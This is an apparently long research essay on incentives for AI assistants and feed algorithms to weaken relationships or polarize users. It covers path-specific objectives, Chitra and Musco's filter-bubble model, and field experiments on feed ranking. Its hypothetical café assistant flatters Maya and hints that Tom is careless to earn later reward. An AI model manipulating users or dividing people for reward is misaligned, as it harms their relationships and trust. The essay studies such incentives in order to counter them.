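In the simplest example from Farquhar and colleagues, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead treat the person's position as delicate and calculate every reward as if the person were still on the path. The robot then gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in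 by accident, the robot takes the short path, because it can respond to the new situation but has no reason to cause it.

The general method has four steps:

1. Choose the variable to protect.
2. Choose a default for the system's behaviour.
3. Estimate how the protected variable would develop under that default.
4. Score each possible action as if the variable had developed that way, whatever the action really does to it, and train on that score.

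The café example shows how this differs from a short horizon or a penalty. Suppose the assistant can give an ordinary reply, worth 0 points, or one of the three replies below (all point values are invented). A cooler partnership would later earn it 3 points because fewer wishes would conflict, and the penalty for cooling the partnership is 5 points.

| Reply | Points now | Points later | Ordinary total | Short horizon | Path-specific | With penalty |
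|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint that Tom is careless | −1 | +3 through the cooler partnership | +2 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Tell Maya she is right and Tom is wrong | +1 | +3 through the cooler partnership | +4 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Teach Maya bookkeeping | −1 | +3 because she makes fewer mistakes | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

A short horizon removes the assistant's reason to hint that Tom is careless, but also its reason to teach Maya bookkeeping. Under the path-specific score, the assistant still has a reason to teach her, because the lesson's benefit doesn't depend on the tie. Of the three, only the penalty discourages the assistant from flattering Maya at Tom's expense. But the penalty would also apply to a true warning about Tom, and a penalty of less than 4 points would not have stopped the flattery.

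None of these remedies would be enough by itself to protect a real tie. A short horizon works only if the company does not later select versions of the assistant by how many users stay. A penalty or a path-specific score needs a measure of the tie, and Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states are hard to observe. The company could count messages and meetings, but an assistant that loses points when the count falls might fill Maya's and Tom's calendars with pointless meetings.

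### How the relationship would have gone otherwise

Penalties and path-specific scores also need a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues describe three. The simplest freezes the variable at its present value, which makes sense only if it would have changed little anyway. Another uses a rule for how such variables usually develop, such as the average rate at which business partners grow apart. This ignores everything particular to Maya and Tom, who may have been about to split up or get married.

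They consider it most principled to simulate what would have happened under a trustworthy default policy. For the café, the default might be an assistant that takes bookings and never discusses people. The random recommender that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022 would be a poor substitute, since random advice about Tom would include insults. Simulating even a sensible default would require a model of how partnerships develop and records that cover both partners. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't supply everything the path-specific score needs, because separating the effect that runs through the tie from the rest requires further assumptions.

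A company could estimate the assistant's average effect on relationships by giving it to some pairs of people and withholding it from others. This would not show how any particular relationship would have gone otherwise. The comparison would also become harder as assistants spread, because people without one would be increasingly unusual.

### Damage that nobody rewards

Even a perfect baseline would not make indifference safe. Farquhar and colleagues argue that removing the incentive to influence a variable protects it only if the variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable because people already encounter influences in many directions.

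They also tested path-specific scores on the news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, a simulation in which users' interests are not stable. The scores protected those interests but let the system earn loyalty through good service. Interests drifted less than with ordinary training, accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Interests still drifted, however, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly.

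Many ties are probably unstable in this sense, because they need regular contact. Suppose a father rings his daughter every week because he can't work his phone, and they usually go on to talk about other things. An assistant that is good at fixing the phone may end those calls, even if its reward does not depend on his daughter. A path-specific score would not prevent this, because the assistant earns its points by fixing the phone.

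Formal definitions disagree about whether this counts as an incentive. It does not under Everitt and colleagues' test, because the change in the relationship does not affect the assistant's reward. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a broader definition for changes in preferences. Under theirs, an incentive exists if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. Extended to relationships, this definition would cover the father's case if every optimal assistant fixes the phone and the calls then stop. The broader definition is more useful to someone who wants to protect relationships, although it also covers a great deal of harmless help.

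The limits in *Constructive Alignment* could also catch accidental damage. They set a cap for each step and a budget for the total, relative to a baseline policy. Both matter for ties, because a cap that allowed a tie to lose 1 per cent of its strength each week would let it lose about 40 per cent in a year. A budget would stop this, but it would also limit the help the father gets with his phone.

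Whether that is worth it depends on what he wants. *Constructive Alignment* treats wants as layered, from momentary urges through practical goals to identity and values. When his phone stops working, the father wants it fixed quickly, and he will give a high rating to an assistant that does so. He may also want to be a parent whose daughter hears from him every week, but his rating of the repair won't reflect that.

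## A network operator that reduces disagreement by separating people

The assistant that fixes the father's phone earns nothing by ending the calls. The company behind a social network may profit from keeping people who disagree apart, since people who rarely meet rarely clash, and users may spend longer on a feed they agree with. Chitra and Musco (2019) built a mathematical model of such a company in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*. They wanted to give a more rigorous basis to the activist Eli Pariser's theory of *filter bubbles*. Pariser argued that recommendation systems surround people with views they already hold, and so drive them apart.

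In the model, users influence each other's opinions, and a *network operator* (Chitra and Musco write "network administrator") decides how much they see of each other, for instance by tuning a news feed. The operator tries to minimise disagreement between people who are in contact. Its objective doesn't favour any particular opinion, and dividing people is not one of its goals.

### How opinions settle

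Users in the model follow a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person *i* has an *innate opinion* sᵢ between −1 and 1, which is the view they would hold without outside influence and which never changes. They also have an *expressed opinion* zᵢ, which does change. The strength of the tie between persons *i* and *j*, wᵢⱼ, is how much they interact. At each step, everyone adopts a weighted average of their own innate opinion and the expressed opinions of their contacts:

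zᵢ ← (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

The innate opinion always has weight 1, so for someone with 20 ties of strength 1 it makes up one part in 21. After enough steps the opinions stop changing, at

z = (L + I)⁻¹s

where s and z list everyone's innate and expressed opinions and I is the identity matrix. L, the network's *Laplacian*, is a matrix with each person's total contact on the diagonal and minus the strength of each tie everywhere else. Contact draws people together, but they usually stop short of full agreement because their innate opinions keep pulling them back.

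*Disagreement*, D = Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)², measures differences between people who are in contact, counting each tie once. *Polarization*, P = Σ (zᵢ − z̄)², measures how far everyone is from the average opinion z̄, whether or not they are in contact. Two strangers with opposite views therefore add to polarization but not to disagreement. Chitra and Musco also define *internal conflict*, Σ (zᵢ − sᵢ)², which measures how far people's expressed opinions are from their innate ones.

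Once opinions have settled, these quantities obey a conservation law:

P + 2D + internal conflict = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

The right-hand side depends only on innate opinions, so the operator cannot change it by rearranging ties. If disagreement falls, polarization or internal conflict has to rise.

### The operator's turn

The model runs in rounds. Users' opinions settle, and the operator then picks the network that gives the least disagreement between those opinions. Opinions settle again in the new network, and the process repeats until nothing changes. Left to itself, the operator would cut every tie, because an empty network contains no disagreement. Chitra and Musco therefore impose two constraints:

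1. The total change to the network must stay within a limit ε. They measure the change by squaring the change in each tie's strength, adding up the squares and taking the square root. It may be at most ε times the same measure of the original tie strengths.
2. Each user's total contact must stay the same.

The second constraint rules out isolation, since everyone keeps as much contact as before, though with different people. Chitra and Musco justify it by arguing that less contact would mean less time spent on the network, which no network operator would want. That is plausible for a company that sells advertising in a feed, but a company whose chatbot competes with friends for people's time has less reason to keep their contact with each other constant.

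### Two people with opposite views

An invented example with two people shows why the operator separates them. One has an innate opinion of +1, the other has an innate opinion of −1, and their tie has strength *w*. The example drops the constraint on total contact because, with only one tie, that constraint would leave the operator nothing to change.

Their expressed opinions settle at plus and minus 1/(1 + 2w). Disagreement is then 4w/(1 + 2w)² and polarization is 2/(1 + 2w)².

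| Tie strength | Expressed opinions | Disagreement | Polarization | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 3 | ±0.14 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.47 |

If a tie has a strength of 1, the operator could reduce disagreement by weakening it to 0.1 or strengthening it to 3. Strengthening it leads to slightly less disagreement than weakening it, and far less polarization. But an operator that takes current opinions as fixed always prefers to weaken the tie, because it counts the disagreement that more contact would cause immediately and ignores the agreement that would follow. With opinions at ±0.33, it expects disagreement of 0.04 if it weakens the tie and 1.33 if it strengthens it.

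For Ana and Ben's assistant, separating them was worthwhile only over a long planning horizon. A short-sighted network operator, by contrast, separates people, while one that foresaw the settled opinions might either weaken or strengthen ties. Disagreement is the same at tie strengths *w* and 1/(4w), so cutting a tie to 0.1 would leave the same disagreement as raising it to 2.5. The operator's choice would depend on which changes it could make.

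### Four people with unchanged contact

In a larger group, the constraint on total contact doesn't prevent separation. Suppose two people have innate opinions of +1 and two others have innate opinions of −1. Each has one unit of contact with the person on their own side and one unit split equally between the two on the other side. The operator can move contact from opponents to allies while keeping each person's total at two.

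Opinions settle at ±1/(1 + 2c), where *c* is each person's contact with the other side. Contact with allies does not affect where they settle. In this group, the limit ε equals the amount of contact per person that the operator can move.

| Change limit ε | Contact with the other side | Disagreement the operator expects | Disagreement once opinions settle | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
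| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 2.78 |

With a limit of 0.5, the operator expects to halve disagreement but raises it instead, because people's opinions move apart by more than the reduced contact offsets. The operator achieves its aim only when it can move more than 0.75 units, and by then polarization has more than quadrupled.

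### Simulations on Reddit and Twitter data

Chitra and Musco ran the model on two real networks. The Twitter network has 548 users who discussed the 2013 Delhi assembly elections and 3,638 ties based on their interactions. The Reddit network has 556 users who posted in the site's politics forum and 8,969 ties. A Reddit tie means that two users had both posted in at least two of the same forums besides politics, so they may never have interacted.

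At a change limit of 0.5, polarization rose about 700-fold on Reddit and about 60-fold on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement also rose whenever the limit was below 0.7, so the operator increased the disagreement it was trying to reduce. Chitra and Musco found this surprising, though the group of four shows one way it can happen. In their review *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement*, Li and Zhao (2021) describe disagreement as shrinking while polarization grows, which leaves out the Reddit result.

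The 700-fold rise is due in large part to a very low starting point. In this model polarization cannot exceed the number of users, so it can grow 700-fold only if opinions start out nearly identical, typically within about 0.04 of the average on a scale from −1 to 1. A limit of 0.5 also allows substantial changes to the network. If all ties were equally strong, the operator could cut a fifth of them and spread the lost contact over the rest. Where few ties connect the camps, the operator could cut all of those.

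The opinions are also uncertain. Software rated the sentiment of users' posts, and Chitra and Musco treated each user's average rating as a settled opinion. They then ran the model backwards to estimate innate opinions, using s = (L + I)z and cutting off anything beyond −1 or 1. For one person, this amounts to

sᵢ = zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)

so every small difference from a contact adds to the estimate. Reddit users in the data have 32 ties on average. If each tie has strength 1, someone whose posts score only 0.03 above those of their contacts gets an innate opinion almost a full point higher. Software that judges the tone of political posts could easily make errors of that size. Chitra and Musco call their estimates rough, and some of the extreme views that emerge when the operator separates people may have come from this calculation.

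### Fragile consensus

Chitra and Musco also proved a theorem that doesn't depend on these data. It concerns the *stochastic block model*, a standard way to generate random networks with communities. There are two communities of *n* people, and everyone has an innate opinion of +1 in one and −1 in the other. Two people in the same community have a tie with probability *p*, and two people in different communities have one with probability *q*, which is no larger than *p*. If every tie had exactly its expected strength, polarization would settle at

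P = 2n / (2nq + 1)²

Chitra and Musco prove that, in large random networks with enough ties, polarization stays within a constant factor of this value with 97 per cent probability.

The product *nq* is the average number of ties a person has to the other community. Suppose each community has 1,000 people. With ten such ties per person, polarization is about 4.5 out of a possible 2,000. With five it is about 17, and with one it is 222. Removing nine in ten of these ties multiplies polarization by 49, even if the operator picks them at random. Ties within a community don't affect polarization, since *p* does not appear in the formula. Chitra and Musco call this state *fragile consensus*, because people seem to agree but depend on a few outside contacts to keep agreeing.

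Whether it counts as consensus depends on the measure. With ten ties to the other side, everyone in one community ends up near +0.05 and everyone in the other near −0.05. The differences are tiny, but the two communities are still easy to tell apart. In *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, Musco (2021) argues for replacing variance-based measures, such as P, with group-based ones, which better match people's perceptions of polarization. By such a measure, this network might count as polarized before any operator interferes.

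### A penalty on concentrated contact

Chitra and Musco's remedy changes the operator's objective to

D + γ Σ wᵢⱼ²

where the sum counts each tie in both directions and γ sets the strength of the penalty. When a person's total contact is fixed, the squares add up to least if the contact is spread evenly. Ten hours a week divided among ten friends give a sum of 10, while ten hours with one friend give 100. The operator therefore makes small changes to many ties instead of large changes to a few.

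With the penalty γ set to 0.2, polarization rose by at most 4 per cent in either network, regardless of the change limit. Disagreement rose by at most 5 per cent. In the group of four, the same penalty stops the operator once contact with the other side has fallen from 1 to 0.92, and polarization rises only from 0.44 to 0.50.

The remedy is more practical than the penalties that Carroll and colleagues tested for recommenders, because the operator only has to know who is in contact with whom, and doesn't have to estimate what people would have believed without its influence. But the remedy may leave a company with 5 per cent more disagreement, so a company that wants less could do about as well by leaving the feed alone. The remedy also penalizes close friendships. With a large γ, the operator would shift contact from a user's best friend to acquaintances.

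### Which new ties people want

Social networks also suggest new contacts, and these suggestions could reduce or increase conflict. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, use the same model of opinions and define conflict as P + D. They prove that a new tie of strength 1 between *i* and *j* changes conflict by

−(zᵢ − zⱼ)² / (1 + r)

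where *r* is a measure of how far apart the two people are in the network. The change is never positive, so new ties cannot increase conflict in this sense, although they can increase disagreement alone. The most useful ties join people who are close in the network but hold very different opinions. Suggestions such as friends of friends also tend to join people who are close in the network, so what users want and what reduces conflict can overlap.

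Wang and Kleinberg tested how much finding real ties and reducing conflict overlap in practice. In the same Reddit and Twitter networks, they hid 100 real ties among false ones and had 13 methods choose between them. Only the real ties that a method chose were added to the network. They then compared how much each method reduced conflict with the best possible reduction. One neural network achieved up to 95 per cent of the best possible reduction on Reddit when there were as many false ties as real ones. The Jaccard index, a simple measure of shared contacts, mostly achieved less than 20 per cent. A method that aimed only to reduce conflict was the worst at finding real ties, but it usually reduced conflict the most because the few it found were very effective.

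Some of the more accurate methods also reduced conflict more, which suggests that a network can serve users' wishes without dividing them. However, the hidden ties were ones people already had, and nobody asked users whether they would accept an introduction to a stranger with opposite politics.

Chitra and Musco's operator moves a fixed amount of contact, whereas a friend suggestion adds a tie. But a feed has limited room, so a new friend's posts may displace someone else's. Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2021), in *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization*, prove that replacing a tie between people who disagree strongly with one between people who disagree little raises P + D. So the effect of a suggestion depends on whose posts the user sees less of afterwards.

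Wang and Kleinberg also point out a paradox. Earlier work on the model defined people's *unhappiness* as disagreement plus internal conflict, that is, the strain of differing from friends and of voicing opinions that are not quite one's own. The conservation law then becomes

conflict + unhappiness = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

so any change to the network that reduces conflict makes people unhappier by the same amount. The two people with opposite views have an unhappiness of 1.71 when their tie has strength 3 and 0.33 when it has strength 0.1. Someone with no ties at all would have an unhappiness of zero. The measure counts the strain of knowing other people and nothing that they give in return, and an assistant that scored itself by its users' stress after conversations with each other could make the same mistake.

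### Separation without an operator that wants it

Bhalla and colleagues also simulated a network in which users drop ties themselves and the platform ignores opinions. In each round, users drop a tenth of the network's ties, and ties between people who disagree are more likely to be dropped. The platform then replaces them with ties between random friends of friends.

Polarization rose sharply only when users dropped ties to people they disagreed with and the platform suggested friends of friends. It stayed low if users dropped ties at random or if the platform suggested random strangers. Bhalla and colleagues had expected users' preference for agreement to be enough on its own. A platform can therefore contribute to separation without gaining from it. In very dense random networks, the combination had little effect because almost anyone may be a friend of a friend.

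Most of these simulations included some ties that nobody could drop, such as those to relatives and colleagues. Without them, the network broke into separate clusters and polarization came close to its maximum. When 5 per cent of ties were permanent, the network stayed connected and polarization remained clearly lower. No real tie is permanent, and an assistant that advised people to see less of difficult relatives would weaken the kind of tie that holds the simulated network together. The slides for *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics* (2023) describe the model as highly stylized.

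Real feeds rank posts rather than adjusting ties directly, and Zhou, Garimella and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, criticise earlier models for ignoring this. They estimate how much each user sees of every other by multiplying how much of the user's feed deals with each topic by how much of the feed's content on that topic comes from each other user. They found that small changes to the mix of topics could reduce P + D, and a company could make such changes to a working feed. They also released data on more than 27,000 users with known opinions, whereas the largest earlier public dataset had about 550. But they looked for changes that reduce polarization and disagreement together, so their results don't show what a company that cared only about disagreement would do to a network of that size.

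### If contact pushes people apart

All these models assume that contact draws opinions together. Some evidence supports this. Wang and Kleinberg chose the Friedkin-Johnsen model partly because a long series of experiments with people had confirmed its predictions. But Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamics of opinion polarization* that these experiments covered small and medium-sized groups, and a feed with millions of users may work differently.

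If people instead move away from views they dislike, an operator that separates them could prevent polarization. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that showing people an article from the opposite perspective can deepen polarization. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, conclude that nobody can tell whether personalized feeds polarize people without knowing how individuals respond to each other and how those responses add up across a network.

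Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024) tested how individuals respond to political arguments in *Polarization on Social Media*. As Keijzer explains in *Should we burst our filter bubbles?* (2024), an interview published by TSE, they recruited 471 people in the Netherlands through Facebook for two experiments. Participants gave their opinions on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals, read arguments from various political positions, and gave their opinions again. They generally moved towards what they had read, and more so when they felt politically close to the source. The researchers found only weak evidence that people moved away from what they read, and only where the disagreement was very large. The effect of reading the arguments had not faded after a week.

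In a simulation using these responses, less personalization led to less polarization. This supports Chitra and Musco's assumption about the direction of influence, but not the size of their effects. It also suggests that averaging may fail for the people who disagree most, whose ties the operator would cut first.

The experiments, like all the models in this section, measured opinions on policy. People can stay close despite a large difference of opinion, or fall out over something unrelated to politics. The operator's score would improve if two brothers who vote differently stopped speaking, but the model has no variable for whether they still like each other. Later experiments on real feeds have measured whether people like each other.

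## What experiments on social media feeds show about polarization

*Affective polarization* is dislike of people in the opposing political group, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Researchers usually measure it with a *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100 degrees. A Democrat might agree with Republicans about taxes and still give them a 20. In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

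### Moving hostile posts up or down

For a long time, only the companies that ran social networks could test a different ranking of posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested one themselves in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, using a browser extension that reorders posts on X (formerly Twitter) before the user sees them. In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used X with this extension for ten days.

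The 2024 version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes how a language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

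The researchers left the feeds unchanged for three days, then pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds for the next seven. In a parallel experiment, they took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and added those that matched each participant's own leanings. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from 0.17 to 4.79, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice the estimates. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

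Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these changes to about 3 and 3.6 years of the national trend. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the changes last. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that nobody knows whether the effects persist. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while browsing, but the final survey showed no significant difference in emotions.

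The two experiments changed exposure to hostile posts by very different amounts. One cut it by 91 per cent, while the other raised it by only 23 per cent, or about 11 posts a day. A small increase in hostile posts may have as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell.

Participants engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. A feed ranked for engagement might therefore spread hostility mainly because it spreads political posts. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X, though they say a larger study might find small changes.

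### What X's own algorithm changed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking algorithm X was using in the summer of 2023, whereas Piccardi and colleagues tested rankings they had designed themselves. At the time, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

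People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on some questions. For example, 25.2 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

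Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization. On a measure that combined it with party loyalty, both estimates were below 0.01 standard deviations. The algorithmic feed may not have had the effect Piccardi and colleagues found because it added a good deal of entertainment as well as politics.

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed at the end. Following someone is a limited tie, since it needs no reply, but the researchers could observe it directly instead of asking about it. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those moved to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. This comparison involved only 556 people, so the difference is about ten people. Most of the new follows went to conservative political activists. The researchers found no significant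 change in how many people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

The new follows also changed what people would see without the algorithm. In a smaller group who shared the contents of their feeds, people exposed to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds.

The evidence that such ties last is indirect. About 10 per cent of people who were already using the algorithm followed conservative accounts, whether or not the researchers switched it off for seven weeks. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. But the researchers did not check again months later on those who had followed new accounts during the experiment. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey missed. If the conclusion is right, removing an algorithm does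 not undo the changes it made to people's ties.

These new ties were mostly to activists whom the users had probably never met, and the study does not report whether anyone dropped a friend. Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts that Democrats saw in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4 per cent in the chronological one. The algorithm therefore did not simply keep political camps apart the way Chitra and Musco's network operator would.

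### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had earlier run larger experiments during the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on polarization.

In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave users of both platforms a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). In another, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months, according to a news release from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). All three experiments changed feeds considerably, but none measurably changed affective polarization.

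The Meta results are compatible with those of Piccardi and colleagues, partly because the experiments changed different things. The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy ones, so its effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to cause hostility. They also excluded people who saw little politics, and about a third of the posts their participants saw were political. But Nyhan and colleagues found that political information and news made up a small fraction of what people on Facebook saw from like-minded sources.

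Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* estimates that the changes in Meta's experiments moved affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with nationwide growth of 1.1. It argues that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to that growth, although it gives other reasons to doubt that social media did. The trial by Stray and colleagues, described below, found an average effect of 0.027 standard deviations, also below 0.03.

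Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. If users keep following the accounts an algorithm led them to, switching it off cannot show its effect. This could explain why political opinions didn't change in Meta's experiments. It explains the results for affective polarization less well, because switching X's algorithm on did not change affective polarization either.

All of these experiments also share a weakness with the A/B tests in the story of X-corp. They change the feeds of some individuals, while the people who write the posts carry on as before. If a ranking rewards insults, writers may learn to produce more of them, and users in both the treatment and control groups will see them. People who leave a platform avoid such posts, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. But deactivation also removes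 everything else on Facebook, so the experiment can't show how much the ranking contributed.

### What people click on and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined whether a feed becomes less divisive if it follows users' stated wishes instead of their clicks. They studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. In each session, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown a user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet, including how it made them feel about their own political group and the opposing one.

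After reading the tweets the algorithm chose, users tended to feel better about their own side and worse about the other. These were reactions to single tweets, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether they add up to a lasting change.

The researchers also ranked the same twenty tweets by how much each user said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile to the other side than the algorithm's. The main reason was that it contained fewer tweets of any kind from the other side, according to a summary of the same title by CloudResearch, the company whose panel supplied the participants.

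That is close to the problem with the flatmates' assistant. A company might have good reasons to replace clicks with survey answers, and its feed would become calmer partly because opponents had disappeared from it. The effect on a relationship would depend on what the system learned. Suppose a woman says she doesn't want to see her cousin's posts about gun laws. A system that scores each post separately could still show her his holiday photos, but one that learned to avoid her cousin would hide those too. Milli and colleagues only re-sorted tweets they had already collected, so nobody used such a feed long enough to show its effects.

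A trial on the social network Bluesky tested whole feeds over a longer period. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed them in chronological order. The third gave less weight to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive dialogue.

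The engagement feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, although they didn't post, like or share differently. The harm in the story of the Cynical Email Helper also begins when people expect more hostility from others. But the Bluesky users were judging a network rather than a particular friend like Julia.

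Users of the third feed saw less toxic content than users of the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. A feed can therefore be less hostile without being less pleasant, at least for Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users.

### Ranking posts by approval from both sides

*Bridging-based ranking* promotes posts that people from opposing groups both approve of, whereas ranking by total approval can promote a post that only one group approves of.

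| Post | Likes from Democrats | Likes from Republicans | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about Republicans | 900 | 20 | 920 | 20 |
| A report on a hospital closing | 300 | 250 | 550 | 250 |

A feed that ranks by total likes puts the joke first. One simple bridging rule scores each post by the lower of its two counts, so it puts the hospital report first. Another thousand likes from Democrats would not raise the joke's score under this rule, so a writer who wants a large audience would have to please some Republicans.

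Under this rule, a video of a kitten would rank above both posts. A feed that promoted only such videos would avoid arguments but wouldn't help people have better ones. Designers who want people to discuss politics therefore have to apply the rule specifically to political posts.

Stray and colleagues tested several forms of bridging on real feeds. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied one of the five methods, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

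| Ranking method | Change to the feed | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects average Republicans and Democrats both to value | Not significant |
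| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five methods, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, equivalent to two and a half years of the national trend. Part of this came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so they warmed to the other party by less than the full 1.5 degrees. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but the researchers found no significant change in empathy for the other party or in support for partisan violence.

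The trial is only weak evidence for bridging itself. Diverse Approval, which comes closest to the definition, had no significant effect alone, and neither did moving constructive posts up without moving toxic ones down. However, all five estimates were in the direction of less polarization, and the two versions of Uprank Bridging did not differ significantly. Diverse Approval also relied on a language model's predictions of what each party's supporters would value. A platform that counted their actual approval might get different results.

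The effects were mixed for companies. Participants spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X, but 0.37 less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. A company that maximised time spent might adopt some of these methods on X and reject them on Facebook. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect on polarization if a platform changed its own ranking, because their extension did not work on phones and could not change what other people posted.

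### Friends in the feed

None of these experiments recorded how often participants saw friends or relatives, or whether they fell out with them. A man can rate Republicans at 10 degrees on a thermometer scale and still call his Republican father every Sunday, and his rating would not show if he stopped. The index that Stray and colleagues used includes how comfortable people are with having friends from the other party, but a person can be comfortable with the idea and have no such friends.

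One experiment came closer by measuring loneliness. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. The extension hid anything it predicted at least a third of readers would consider rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. The main analysis covers 664 people.

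Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding random posts from some people in the control group did not change their mental health, so the effect seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular.

The rise in symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary personal accounts, rather than from celebrities and organisations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than around people they know. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that a hostile post from someone close to the user also contains information about what people around the user are discussing. For example, a woman whose feed hides her brother's furious post about his employer may not learn that he has lost his job. They propose that platforms could filter posts from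 peers more lightly, or put a warning on toxic posts and let users decide whether to read them.

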